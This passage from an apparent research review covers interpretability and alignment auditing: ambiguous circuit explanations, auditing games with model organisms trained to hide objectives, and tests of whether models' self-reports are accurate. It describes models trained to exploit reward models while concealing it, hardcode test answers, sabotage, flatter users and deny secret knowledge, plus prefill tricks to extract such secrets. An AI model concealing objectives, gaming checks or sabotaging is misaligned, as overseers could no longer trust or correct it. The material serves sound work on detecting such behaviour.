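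The researchers first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour when everything else is cut away. They found 85 that did so perfectly. On average, there were about 536 consistent ways to label a circuit's neurons as logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They then worked in the other direction, choosing two algorithms and searching for places in the network where each could be running. They found 159 mappings with an IIA of 1, including some for each algorithm.

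In the shapes task, swaps distinguished the two proposals because both were explanations of the same four neurons. Here, each algorithm could be matched to its own set of neurons, with its own way of reading them.

Larger networks had more explanations. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, though the decline levelled off after four tasks.

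These networks are tiny, and Méloux and colleagues accept that language models may behave differently, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

Two explanations that place the same algorithm in different neurons are a smaller problem for an audit than two that describe different algorithms. Bayat Makou and colleagues found the smaller problem in language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, such as giving D after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers extracted 75 circuits, using common words for some and rare words for others.

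The circuits were less specialised than they looked, because connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99 percent of their performance. Even repeating the search with words of the same frequency produced different circuits. On a control task where the models really did use two different rules, the same procedure detected the difference.

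The study also found a flaw in a common way of scoring circuits. Many researchers keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, including those the search rejected. This raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

### When the map does the work

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task if the map between them can be arbitrarily complicated. The most important assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations, so each layer retains everything about the input. The others are that each layer can still lead to any answer and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables.

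This is because the map can work like an enormous lookup table. Each activation identifies its input, so the table can list the value that the algorithm's variable would have for that input. When a swap should change the answer, the table can supply an activation that produces the new one. The IIA is then perfect even if the network never computed the variable. An activation reader creates the same problem if it works out an answer itself and attributes it to the model.

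Sutter and colleagues then showed that ordinary training can find maps like this. Their task was to complete sentences in which two people, such as Juana and Kristi, find something and one gives it to the other. After "Kristi gave it to", the correct next word is "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks the order of the names and then picks one. With a sufficiently complex map, language models with random weights reached an IIA of 100 percent. These models could not do the task, so the score must have come from the map.

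Simpler maps gave more sensible results. When the researchers allowed only linear maps, which here amount to rotations, the score rose as the model improved during training and approached 100 percent only at the end. Sutter and colleagues find it intuitive that linear maps reveal what the network computes while complex maps add computation of their own, but they say they cannot justify this formally. Even a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, which suggests that the map had learned part of the task itself.

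### Restricting the map and predicting new cases

One reply is to allow only linear maps anyway. This assumes that networks store causal variables linearly, which is plausible because later layers can easily use information stored that way. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, know of no pretrained language model in which researchers have found a causal variable stored differently. However, researchers have found non-linear storage in small recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time. A search limited to linear maps would miss a variable stored non-linearly in a language model, so the lack of examples is weak evidence.

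*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) goes further and fixes the map in advance. It keeps some of the network's activations unchanged and learns no translation, so the map can't have learned to solve the task itself. However, a fixed map can miss variables that the network spreads across many neurons.

These restrictions do not have to leave exactly one explanation. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that, under certain linearity assumptions, the remaining explanations differ only in how they scale and shift the values of the hidden variables, which is as harmless as the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a case in which several explanations fit the behaviour, but intervening on single components rules out all but one.

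Geiger, Harding and Icard place more weight on prediction. They accept the theorem and its consequence that, in a minimal sense, such a network implements every algorithm that fits. But they argue that most of these descriptions explain little, because we can't use them to predict what the network will do next. Suppose a child can say whether two pairs of shapes and faces show the same relation. If the child does this by comparing the pairs, they should also be able to do it with arrows pointing up and down. If they can't, we had the wrong algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work by Huang and colleagues (2025), who used variables located with linear maps to help predict a language model's behaviour on altered tasks, such as comparing prices in an unfamiliar currency.

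The complex maps fail this kind of test. When Sutter and colleagues tested them on sentences with names that were not in the training data, their IIA was low. The same maps had done well on new sentences with names from the training data, so holding back a random part of the data is not enough. The new cases have to differ from the training cases in some way that is irrelevant to the proposed algorithm.

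An explanation may also be right for some inputs and wrong for others, and an average over inputs hides this. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) sorts inputs into groups whose internal states are interchangeable and trains a classifier to recognise inputs for which the explanation should hold. This would help auditors, who often need to explain a single transcript.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets us predict and control the model. They cite a dispute over distributed alignment search. Critics warned that a swap can change the model's answer through a pathway that is normally dormant. Defenders replied that the method still predicted and controlled behaviour.

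Whether that reply succeeds depends on our goal. Any pathway that works can be used to stop a model from giving bad answers, but a dormant pathway can't explain why the model gave a particular answer last week, because it did not produce that answer. To explain Gemma's mistake, an investigator would have to locate the range using a few pairs of numbers, then hold the map fixed and test it on new numbers and differently written functions. They would also have to ablate the state in ordinary runs, to check that Gemma uses it when nobody is intervening.

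## What do models with planted secrets let us check?

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a secret and ask someone else to find it.

One team trains a model to have a known flaw or secret, and usually also trains it not to admit this. Auditors receive the model and some tools but don't know the secret. A grader then compares their report with the record of the training, which serves as the answer key. Researchers call a model trained this way a "model organism," after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

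### A model that exploits its graders

Marks and colleagues built the best-known example in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the model as a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its secret concerned reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. A chatbot that learns a reward model's quirks can get high scores for bad answers.

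In the first stage of training, the model was trained on invented documents about a fictional paper attributed to researchers at the University of Oxford. The paper listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and others were dangerous, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. In the second stage, example answers and reinforcement learning taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences while concealing that it was doing so.

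Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its secret, and three found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). A human team can do this only once, because afterwards it knows the answer, so later researchers used AI agents instead. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent succeeded in 13 percent of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first ideas, and combining the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42 percent.

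These early successes depended on the training data. Bricken's agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents. The autoencoder may therefore have worked as a way to search for incriminating text. In a real audit there may be no such text to find, because a flaw can arise without specific documents that teach it.

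### The same game without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reran the game in 2026. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it did not know about the original experiment. The auditor could talk to the model in every run. Depending on the run, it could also search the training data, read sparse autoencoder features, or read descriptions produced by a natural language autoencoder. The researchers trained both kinds of autoencoder on generic text without the invented documents.

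To win, the agent had to find the root cause of the model's odd habits, not just list them, by showing that the model had learned that these habits were documented biases of reward models. It could do this by naming the Oxford study, finding training data that described the biases, or showing that the model's internals represented its own behaviour as reward-model bias. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. Two of the researchers had marked 22 reports by hand and adjusted the grading rules until Claude's grades matched theirs.

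| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding the natural language autoencoder |
|---|---|
| None | Win rate of 12 to 15 percent, compared with under 3 percent |
| First stage only, including the invented documents | No benefit, because searching already worked well |
| All stages | Higher win rate |

In a typical success without training data, the agent asked for something like a recipe, got one containing chocolate, and ran the autoencoder on the answer. The autoencoder's output described the chocolate as an example of known reward-model biases. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any condition. They had features for individual habits but not for the idea that connected them. Agents with all the training data did worse than agents with only the first stage's data, because they expected the problem to come from later training and mostly searched the data from those later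 stages.

This is a real improvement, but at least 85 percent of the reports written without training data still missed the root cause. The grader could pick out the correct reports, but an auditor of an ordinary model who received eight conflicting reports would have to decide which one to believe.

The researchers also used earlier work on this model to choose which layer to train the autoencoder on. That work had found a feature for reward-model bias just before the middle of the network, so they used that layer. The output of an autoencoder trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the network mentioned particular biases but never reward models.

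It is also unclear whether the winning descriptions came from the activations, because the verbalizer started as a copy of the model organism and so already contained information about the biases. It might have detected only signs of a chocolate recipe in the activations and filled in the rest from that information. This hardly matters for the game, since the organism must have learned about the biases either way, but it does matter for the claim that the target was representing reward models when it added the chocolate. Giving the verbalizer activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would help separate the two explanations.

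### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

Testing a tool on a single model can't show whether it works in general. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These included flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety and subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. The team taught each behaviour in two ways and trained the models not to confess in two ways, with one version for each combination.

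Half of the models learned from conversations that demonstrated the behaviour. The other half learned from 40,000 documents describing tests in which a fictional model called PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. The system prompt then identified these models as PRISM-4. To train the models not to confess, the team found prompts that made them confess and rewrote the answers to remove the confessions. Some models learned only from the rewritten answers. Others also learned from the original confessions, as examples of what to avoid, and these models were harder to audit.

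The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run it listed ten possible behaviours, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
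| Supplying the first words of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools only changed how the auditor prompted the model. Without the helper, the same techniques did no better than chat. Tools that read or altered activations raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, these tools lowered the rate by almost 4 percentage points.

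Some individual results were more impressive. With chat alone, the auditor found one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. It found the bias in 8 runs with sparse autoencoder features about regulation and government, and in 14 with an activation oracle, but in 15 with each of two prompting tools.

A tool could also find the right evidence without helping the auditor. One model cheated on impossible coding problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the auditor kept asking generic questions about code. Steering models towards honesty made the audits worse, because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have and the auditor investigated those faults.

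The success rates measure how often the auditor found the planted behaviour, not how many of its guesses were true, so an auditor can succeed even if nine of its ten guesses are wrong. A guess that doesn't match the planted behaviour may still be true. Llama already had other behaviours before the training, and Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor might find a real problem that nobody planted.

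Measuring how often an audit wrongly accuses a model requires testing models without the planted flaw. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two. A person working with an automated agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and cleared both benign ones. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal the sabotage, and two benign models are too few to show that false accusations are rare, since an auditor who wrongly accused half of all benign models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

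### Secrets that a model uses but denies

Sometimes the planted secret is a piece of knowledge. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three types of model to use a fact and deny knowing it. The first gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never states it. The second follows instructions encoded in Base64 but won't reveal what they say. The third gives advice suited to a woman, or in another version a man, but claims not to know the user's gender.

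The secret word never appears in the first model's training data, which contains only hints. The data therefore can't show that the model learned the word. To test whether it had, the researchers asked the model for hints about any word it liked and checked whether it chose the secret one. On this and similar tests, the trained models did about as well as ordinary models that had the secret in their prompts.

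A smaller model then tried to guess each secret from a conversation. Its guesses improved in most settings when it was also given words and features read from the activations. The same information taken from the original model, before it learned the secret, generally did not help, so the improvement came from what the training had added and not merely from having more text to work with.

For direct questions about the secret, a simpler method worked better than reading activations. The researchers started the model's answer with words such as "My secret is:" and let it continue. This succeeded more than 90 percent of the time for the encoded instructions and the user's gender. Reading activations worked less well partly because a model can refuse to answer without using its secret, so an auditor who finds no sign of a secret in a refusal can't conclude that the model has none.

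### What the answer key contains

For all these models, researchers know the training data and can measure how often the behaviour occurs. They can also test whether a model knows a fact, as Cywiński and colleagues did. The statement that a model *has an objective* is an interpretation of this evidence.

Suppose the model from the first game puts chocolate in a curry. It may be trying to get a high score from a reward model, it may have 47 separate habits and also know that a paper lists them, or it may be behaving like the models in the documents it read, as the PRISM-4 models did. All three explanations predict the chocolate. An auditor could also win whichever one is true, because the 2026 grading rules cover whether the model knows that its habits are documented biases but not whether it is pursuing a high score.

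The five biases left out of the second stage offer a partial test. We would not expect a model that had only learned 47 habits to show the other five. But a model might show them either because it was trying to please reward models or because it was imitating the documents, so a positive result would leave both explanations open.

### Traces of narrow training

Planted secrets may also be unusually easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 model organisms by running each one, and the model from which it was made, on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text. For each of the first five tokens, they calculated

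δ = average of (h_after − h_before),

where h_before and h_after are the activations before and after the special training. The web text had nothing to do with the secret, so we might expect δ to contain little information about it. In fact it often revealed the topic. One model had acquired a love of cats from training on lists of numbers. When the researchers added δ to its activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it started writing about "cozy cat coffee".

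An agent with this information and five questions for each model identified the general subject of the training for 91 percent of the organisms. An agent that could ask 50 questions but had no access to activations identified it for 39 percent.

Minder and colleagues think this is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cake, a model can improve its predictions by representing cake all the time. They tested this in three models by resetting the activations along the direction of δ to their original values. All three got worse at predicting the special training data, and two got better at predicting ordinary text. The broad training that turns a model into a chatbot left little or no such trace.

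They then mixed unrelated text into the training. Even one unrelated example for every ten special ones greatly weakened the traces, though some models then learned the planted facts less well. The same problem had already affected an earlier draft by Cywiński and colleagues. They had trained the secret-word model without unrelated conversations, which made the methods that read activations look unrealistically good, so they retrained it with ten unrelated examples for every one about the secret.

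### One quirk, many ways to train it

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method matters. They trained 61 small models using seven methods, giving each model one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They adjusted the training until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, so a tool's success should depend on how the quirk was trained in and not on how strong it was.

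The differences were large, and the ranking of the training methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the underlying model. Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably help either. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the quirk clearly harder to find in two, clearly easier in two, and made little difference in four.

Two methods tended to produce quirks that were harder to identify. In one, researchers rewrote or added to the data used in a late stage of the model's original training, so the model learned the quirk along with everything else. In the other, distillation, they trained a new model on the answers of one that already had the quirk. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1 percent of the time in the directly trained models and 16.3 percent in the distilled ones. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the distilled models are harder because they learn from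 a model's ordinary writing rather than unnatural training documents.

Most of the tools' best results also required a copy of the model from before the quirk was planted, and auditors of commercial models often have no suitable copy. The models with planted quirks had only about a billion parameters, so the exact rates may not apply to larger ones. But a tool's high score on one of these models is weak evidence that it will do well on another.

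### From planted secrets to natural behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues found that activation readers did not help to predict the causes of natural behaviour. They think the same tools succeed in auditing games because a planted secret is absent from the text, which makes it stand out among the model's active concepts. To find the secret word in the hint-giving model, for example, one can look at which concepts are active just as it begins to answer and pick one that the conversation hasn't mentioned. In their own experiments, the cause was a feature of the prompt, such as a parameter's name, so it did not stand out in this way.

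This explanation is plausible, but whether the behaviour is natural isn't the only difference between the two kinds of test. In an auditing game, auditors try to find out what a model learned in training, while Karvonen and colleagues tried to find out which part of a prompt mattered. A fairer comparison would use an accidental behaviour caused by the training data.

Even so, an imperfect answer key may be better than none. Karvonen and colleagues defend their proxy test by arguing that its questions resemble the real ones, so failing it is a bad sign for harder cases. The same argument applies to planted secrets. Sheshadri and colleagues add that nobody knows which kind of training best matches future models, so researchers should test tools on models trained in many different ways.

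Models with planted secrets give stronger grounds for rejecting a tool than for approving one. If narrow training makes secrets easy to read, a tool that can't find them is unlikely to find subtler ones. But a tool can also fail because the model organism was badly made. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 19 of the small models with harmless quirks. A simple tool that turns activations into likely next words revealed quirks more easily in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Some of the tool's failures may therefore come from damage done by the training.

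Wang and colleagues want organisms that resemble the original model in everything except the planted behaviour. They trained models to show biases in medical questions, such as choosing low doses for Asian patients, and then moved the weights part of the way back:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights.

The value of q sets how much of its special training the model keeps, from all of it at q = 1 to none at q = 0. In one model with a bias about age, the bias was about as strong at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, but at q = 0.6 it was too weak to use. As q fell, the model's medical accuracy and style of reasoning moved back towards those of the original model.

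They also advise against routinely mixing in chat data, contrary to Minder and colleagues. In all six comparisons, mixing made the model's written reasoning easier to distinguish from the original model's, for example because it used more bullet points. However, these medical models had almost no readable traces in their activations even without mixing, so there was little for mixing to remove. It may still be worthwhile for models trained on documents about a single topic.

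More realistic model organisms were not consistently harder or easier to audit. Among the models with a racial bias, those that had kept more medical knowledge revealed more about the bias in both their activations and their written reasoning. Among those with a gender bias, the models that had kept more conversational ability revealed less about the bias in their activations.

Resembling the original model is also only a proxy for resembling a model that went wrong by accident. Flaws that developers have traced to their source would be a better standard, because nobody designed them for an auditor to find. One example is Claude's Russian replies, which developers traced to mistranslated training examples.

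## When can a model's report about itself be verified?

Auditors can also ask a model about itself. The models in the auditing games hid their secrets because researchers had trained them to, but a model may describe itself wrongly even if nobody taught it to conceal anything. People do this too. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers favoured the pair on the far right but gave other reasons for their choice, and nearly all of them denied that position had affected it. They had little reason to lie, so they were presumably sincere.

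Whether anyone can catch such a mistake in a model depends on what the model is reporting.

| Report | Example | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| A prediction of its own behaviour | "I would answer with an even number" | What it does when someone runs the prompt |
| A disposition from training | "I like taking risks" | The training record and the resulting behaviour |
| A state that researchers have just inserted | "I notice a thought about bread" | The record of the insertion |
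| The reason for a past answer | "I chose B because of the evidence" | The answer after someone changes the evidence |
| A feeling or experience | "This feels unpleasant" | No agreed check |

Checking a model's explanation of a past answer requires a counterfactual test, including when investigators question a model after an incident. Madsen and colleagues, who devised the test with the edited résumé, also asked models to list the words they needed to judge a film review, then blanked out those words and asked for a new judgment. If the model could still judge the review, the words were less necessary than its list implied. No kind of explanation worked best for every model. On film reviews, proposed edits were more faithful for Llama 2, and lists of important words were more faithful for Mistral, so the faithfulness of one model's explanations of a given type is weak evidence about another's.

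### Predictions and privileged access

A model's prediction of its own behaviour is easy to check, because anyone with access to the model can run the prompt. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models questions such as whether they would answer a prompt with an even or an odd number, or what the second character of their answer would be. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning. At first, they were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer. GPT-4o's accuracy on new sets of prompts rose from 32.6 to 49.4 percent after it was trained on examples of its own behaviour.

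An outsider who had studied the same examples might predict the model equally well, so this does not show self-knowledge. To test for that, Binder and colleagues trained a second model on the first one's behaviour. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8 percent of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4 percent of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6 percent of the time. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result.

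Philosophers use the term *privileged access* for a way of knowing one's own mental states that other people don't have. For a model, we can measure it as

advantage = accuracy of the model about itself − accuracy of the best outsider with the same evidence.

A report shows introspection in this stricter sense only if the advantage is above zero. Llama's advantage was about 17 percentage points over the outsider that Binder and colleagues tried, though a better outsider might have narrowed the gap.

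Two studies from 2025 show how apparent introspection can fail this test. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models'. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* adds that similarity between models largely explained any advantage a model seemed to have when reporting on itself.

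The other study, *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, by Song, Lederman and colleagues, examined models' reports of their temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the program picks each token. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), a model that had just written a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature, whatever the real setting, and one that had written a factual sentence reported a low one. A different model could infer the temperature just as accurately from the same prompt and sentence, so the reports relied on clues that anyone could read.

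A task based on a model's activations may not require access to them. In one experiment, models learned to predict labels that researchers computed from the models' own activations. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a simple classifier given only the input words did at least as well.

Binder and colleagues suggest that their models succeeded by simulating themselves. Given "Near the summits of Mount", a model might compute in its early layers that it would continue with "Fuji", then work out in later layers that the second character is "u". This would explain why the models could not predict features of longer outputs, such as the main character's name in a story they would write, since no model can work out a whole story before producing its first token. The models also had no advantage in predicting whether a hint or a question like "Are you sure?" would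 sway them. Llama was right about itself 74.5 percent of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5 percent of the time. Karvonen and colleagues, who trained models to predict how edited prompts would change their behaviour, do not claim that the models did so through privileged access.

### General tendencies

An auditor usually wants to know about a tendency, such as how often a model gives in to pressure, rather than one character of one answer. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared 12 models' predictions about themselves with their behaviour on nine sets of tests. One set measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, separately for each exam subject. A model with self-knowledge should be able to predict in which subjects it gives in most. The score was the correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 1 is a perfect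 match and 0 is no relationship.

| Question | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| What would you do? (description of the situation only) | 0.04 |
| What would you do? (with the exact test questions) | 0.24 |
| What would capable AI agents in general do? (with the exact test questions) | 0.28 |
| Average of what other models predicted about themselves (with the exact test questions) | 0.35 |

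Asking models about themselves was no more informative than asking them about AI systems in general, and it produced more flattering answers. On tests where a high rate was harmful, models given only a description of the situation predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. The largest models showed no clear improvement in self-knowledge.

The contrast with Binder's results makes sense if models predict themselves by simulation. A model can compute one short answer as it reads the question, but it never computes how it would behave across hundreds of conversations. Blandfort and Pawar propose a similar explanation, and note that a model could still answer well if it had a record of its past behaviour. But when they supplied such a record, another model that read it predicted the behaviour better than the model itself did. A model's statement that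 it would not do something harmful is therefore poor reassurance, even if it is sincere.

### Tendencies that researchers have trained in

Models sometimes report tendencies they have just acquired. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of decisions, such as consistently risky ones, and then asked them about their attitude to risk. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) note in *Self-Interpretability* that the models reported the tendency with significant accuracy, even though neither the examples nor the prompt described them as risk-takers. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that a single steering vector could reproduce the effect and that the representations behind the effect were domain-specific. *Introspection Adapters* (2026), which trains models to report what they have learned,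 describes the ability as unreliable without such training.

Plunkett and colleagues tested whether models could report something more precise. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with a different kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, was always choosing between two flats. Each flat had five attributes, such as ceiling height, and Macbeth picked the one with the higher score:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₅a₅,

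where each a is the value of an attribute on a common scale and each w is a random weight between −100 and 100. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character without ever stating the weights. Because the weights were random, common sense was no guide to whether Macbeth wanted high ceilings or low ones.

The training record contains the intended weights, but a model might not have learned them exactly. Plunkett and colleagues therefore used 50 new choices per character to estimate the weights that each model actually used. They then asked the model, in separate conversations, how heavily it weighed each attribute. The correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original models, without the training, it was 0.10 and −0.01. After further training on examples of accurate reports, the correlations for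 characters left out of those examples rose to 0.74 and 0.75. This further training also improved reports about choices that the researchers had not altered.

Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected. Training a model to choose as Macbeth does may also teach it to describe Macbeth's preferences, without the model examining how it chooses. The same explanation could account for Betley's results. If so, the reports in both cases would be accurate, but the process they describe would not have caused them.

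### Comparing the task with the testimony

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* requires a model's reports about itself to be both accurate and causal, and looks inside the network for evidence that they are causal. It repeats the experiment on Qwen3-32B, an open model whose training researchers can follow. Early in training, the model's choices already correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only about 0.25. Later, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although the training never included a report.

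Whether a model can report its learned preferences accurately seems to depend on where in the network they are. A smaller model with 14 billion parameters could not report its preference weights accurately when training adjusted all its layers. It did much better when training adjusted only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. The preferences may have to appear early enough in the network for later layers to put them into words.

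The researchers then built 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair learned the same character from the same data and chose well, but only one reported its weights accurately. For every trained component, they estimated how much it contributed to the choices and how much to the reports. This gave two lists of numbers for each model, c and r, which they compared using

similarity = (c · r) / (‖c‖ ‖r‖).

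The value is 1 if the two lists have the same pattern and 0 if they are unrelated. It averaged 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones. In an intervention, the researchers kept only the components that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer components to recover the same share of the training's effect, which supported the finding.

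This comparison doesn't require anyone to understand the report, so it might help where behaviour can't be used to check it. For now, it separates groups better than individual models because the scores varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.26 and 0.10. If the scores followed bell curves, a randomly chosen accurate reporter would score higher than a randomly chosen inaccurate one only about 82 percent of the time. The paper also notes that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", which reaches the right answer through an unrelated process.

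A high score is also weaker evidence outside this setting. The preference that drives a model's choices could cause the model to report the opposite preference, and that report would be false. The method also needs a task to compare with the report. For a report about how a model chooses flats, the task is choosing flats, but it is unclear what the task would be for a report of discomfort.

### Concept injection

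The most direct way to know what a report should say is to put a state into the model and ask about it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, calls this concept injection:

1. Ask the model to tell you about a word, such as "bread", and record the activation just before it answers. Subtract the average activation for other words to get a vector for the concept.
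2. In a new conversation, tell the model that researchers may inject thoughts into it, and ask whether it notices one and what it is about.
3. Add the vector to the activations in some trials and nothing in others.

A trial counts as a success if the model coherently says that it notices a thought, names the right concept, and reports noticing before it mentions the word. The last condition excludes trials in which the model writes about bread, for example, and then infers the thought from its own words. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials. It and the other Claude models in public use raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The injections did not make the model say yes to unrelated questions.

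Other researchers have since found similar results in open models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two large language models. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tested Gemma-3-27B, which also takes images, and required the model to report the concept as a thought rather than as something in the picture.

| Study | Model | Noticed an injection | Noticed it and named the concept | False alarms |
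|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | – | about 20% | 0 in 100 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | up to 53.9% | up to 13.9% | 0 in 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | up to 31.7% | up to 12.9% | 0 in 50 |
| *Did I See It or Think It?* | Gemma-3-27B | 45% | 33% | 3 in 972 |

The gap between noticing and naming suggests that the models often detect that something is wrong without identifying what it is. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" about 75 percent of the time, whatever the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, who may notice a real disturbance and then invent its content. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) also supports a distinction between detecting an injection and naming the concept, finding largely separate mechanisms for the two in Gemma. Some features respond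 to many kinds of injection and suppress other features that would otherwise make the model deny noticing one. Naming the concept depends mostly on later layers.

### What the model notices

Lindsey requires a model's report about its internal state to be accurate and to depend on that state. The dependence must run through the network, not through text the model has already written. The model must also represent the fact that it has the thought, and not just have a tendency to say "bread". Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments do not demonstrate this directly.

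Singh and colleagues use a simple rule to explain why introspection is hard to demonstrate. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever an activation was unusually large could detect injections reliably, but we wouldn't say it was examining its own thoughts. To find out what models respond to, the researchers added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these as injected thoughts. Both still failed to distinguish injections from these prompts when "manipulation of the text" was offered as a third answer. The models may have been reporting only that something was unusual.

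An injection also leaves traces that are easy to find. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered the activations for one of nine sentences and asked the open model OLMo 3 32B which one it was. A simple probe on the model's activations found the right sentence 37.2 percent of the time before the model had any training, and 98.3 percent of the time early in training, when the model itself was still at chance, about 11 percent. By the end of training, the model reached 89.6 percent. A model that locates such a disturbance has therefore reported something that is easy to read from its activations, which is little evidence that it could report a complicated plan.

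### From prompted to unprompted reports

When a model correctly reports an injected concept, this shows that its words can depend on its internal state under those conditions. We can't infer from this how far to trust a model that says it has noticed something odd outside such an experiment. When Lindsey asked Claude Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, its answers suggested awareness of the concept in only 2 of 50 injected trials. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a similar question produced fewer detections and more false alarms in both models tested.

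The surrounding text can also lead a model to report an injection that didn't happen. When *Latent Introspection* (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B a document arguing that models can introspect, the model reported an injection in 97 percent of the trials that had none.

Even an unchanged error rate would mean something different in ordinary use. Suppose a model reports 20 percent of injections and raises a false alarm in 0.3 percent of other trials. If p is the share of trials with an injection, the probability that a report is correct is

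0.20p / (0.20p + 0.003(1 − p)).

When half the trials in an experiment have an injection, a model's report of one is correct over 98 percent of the time. If a comparable disturbance occurs in only one conversation in a thousand, that falls to about 6 percent. In either setting, the lack of a report is weak evidence that there was no disturbance, because the model misses 80 percent of injections.

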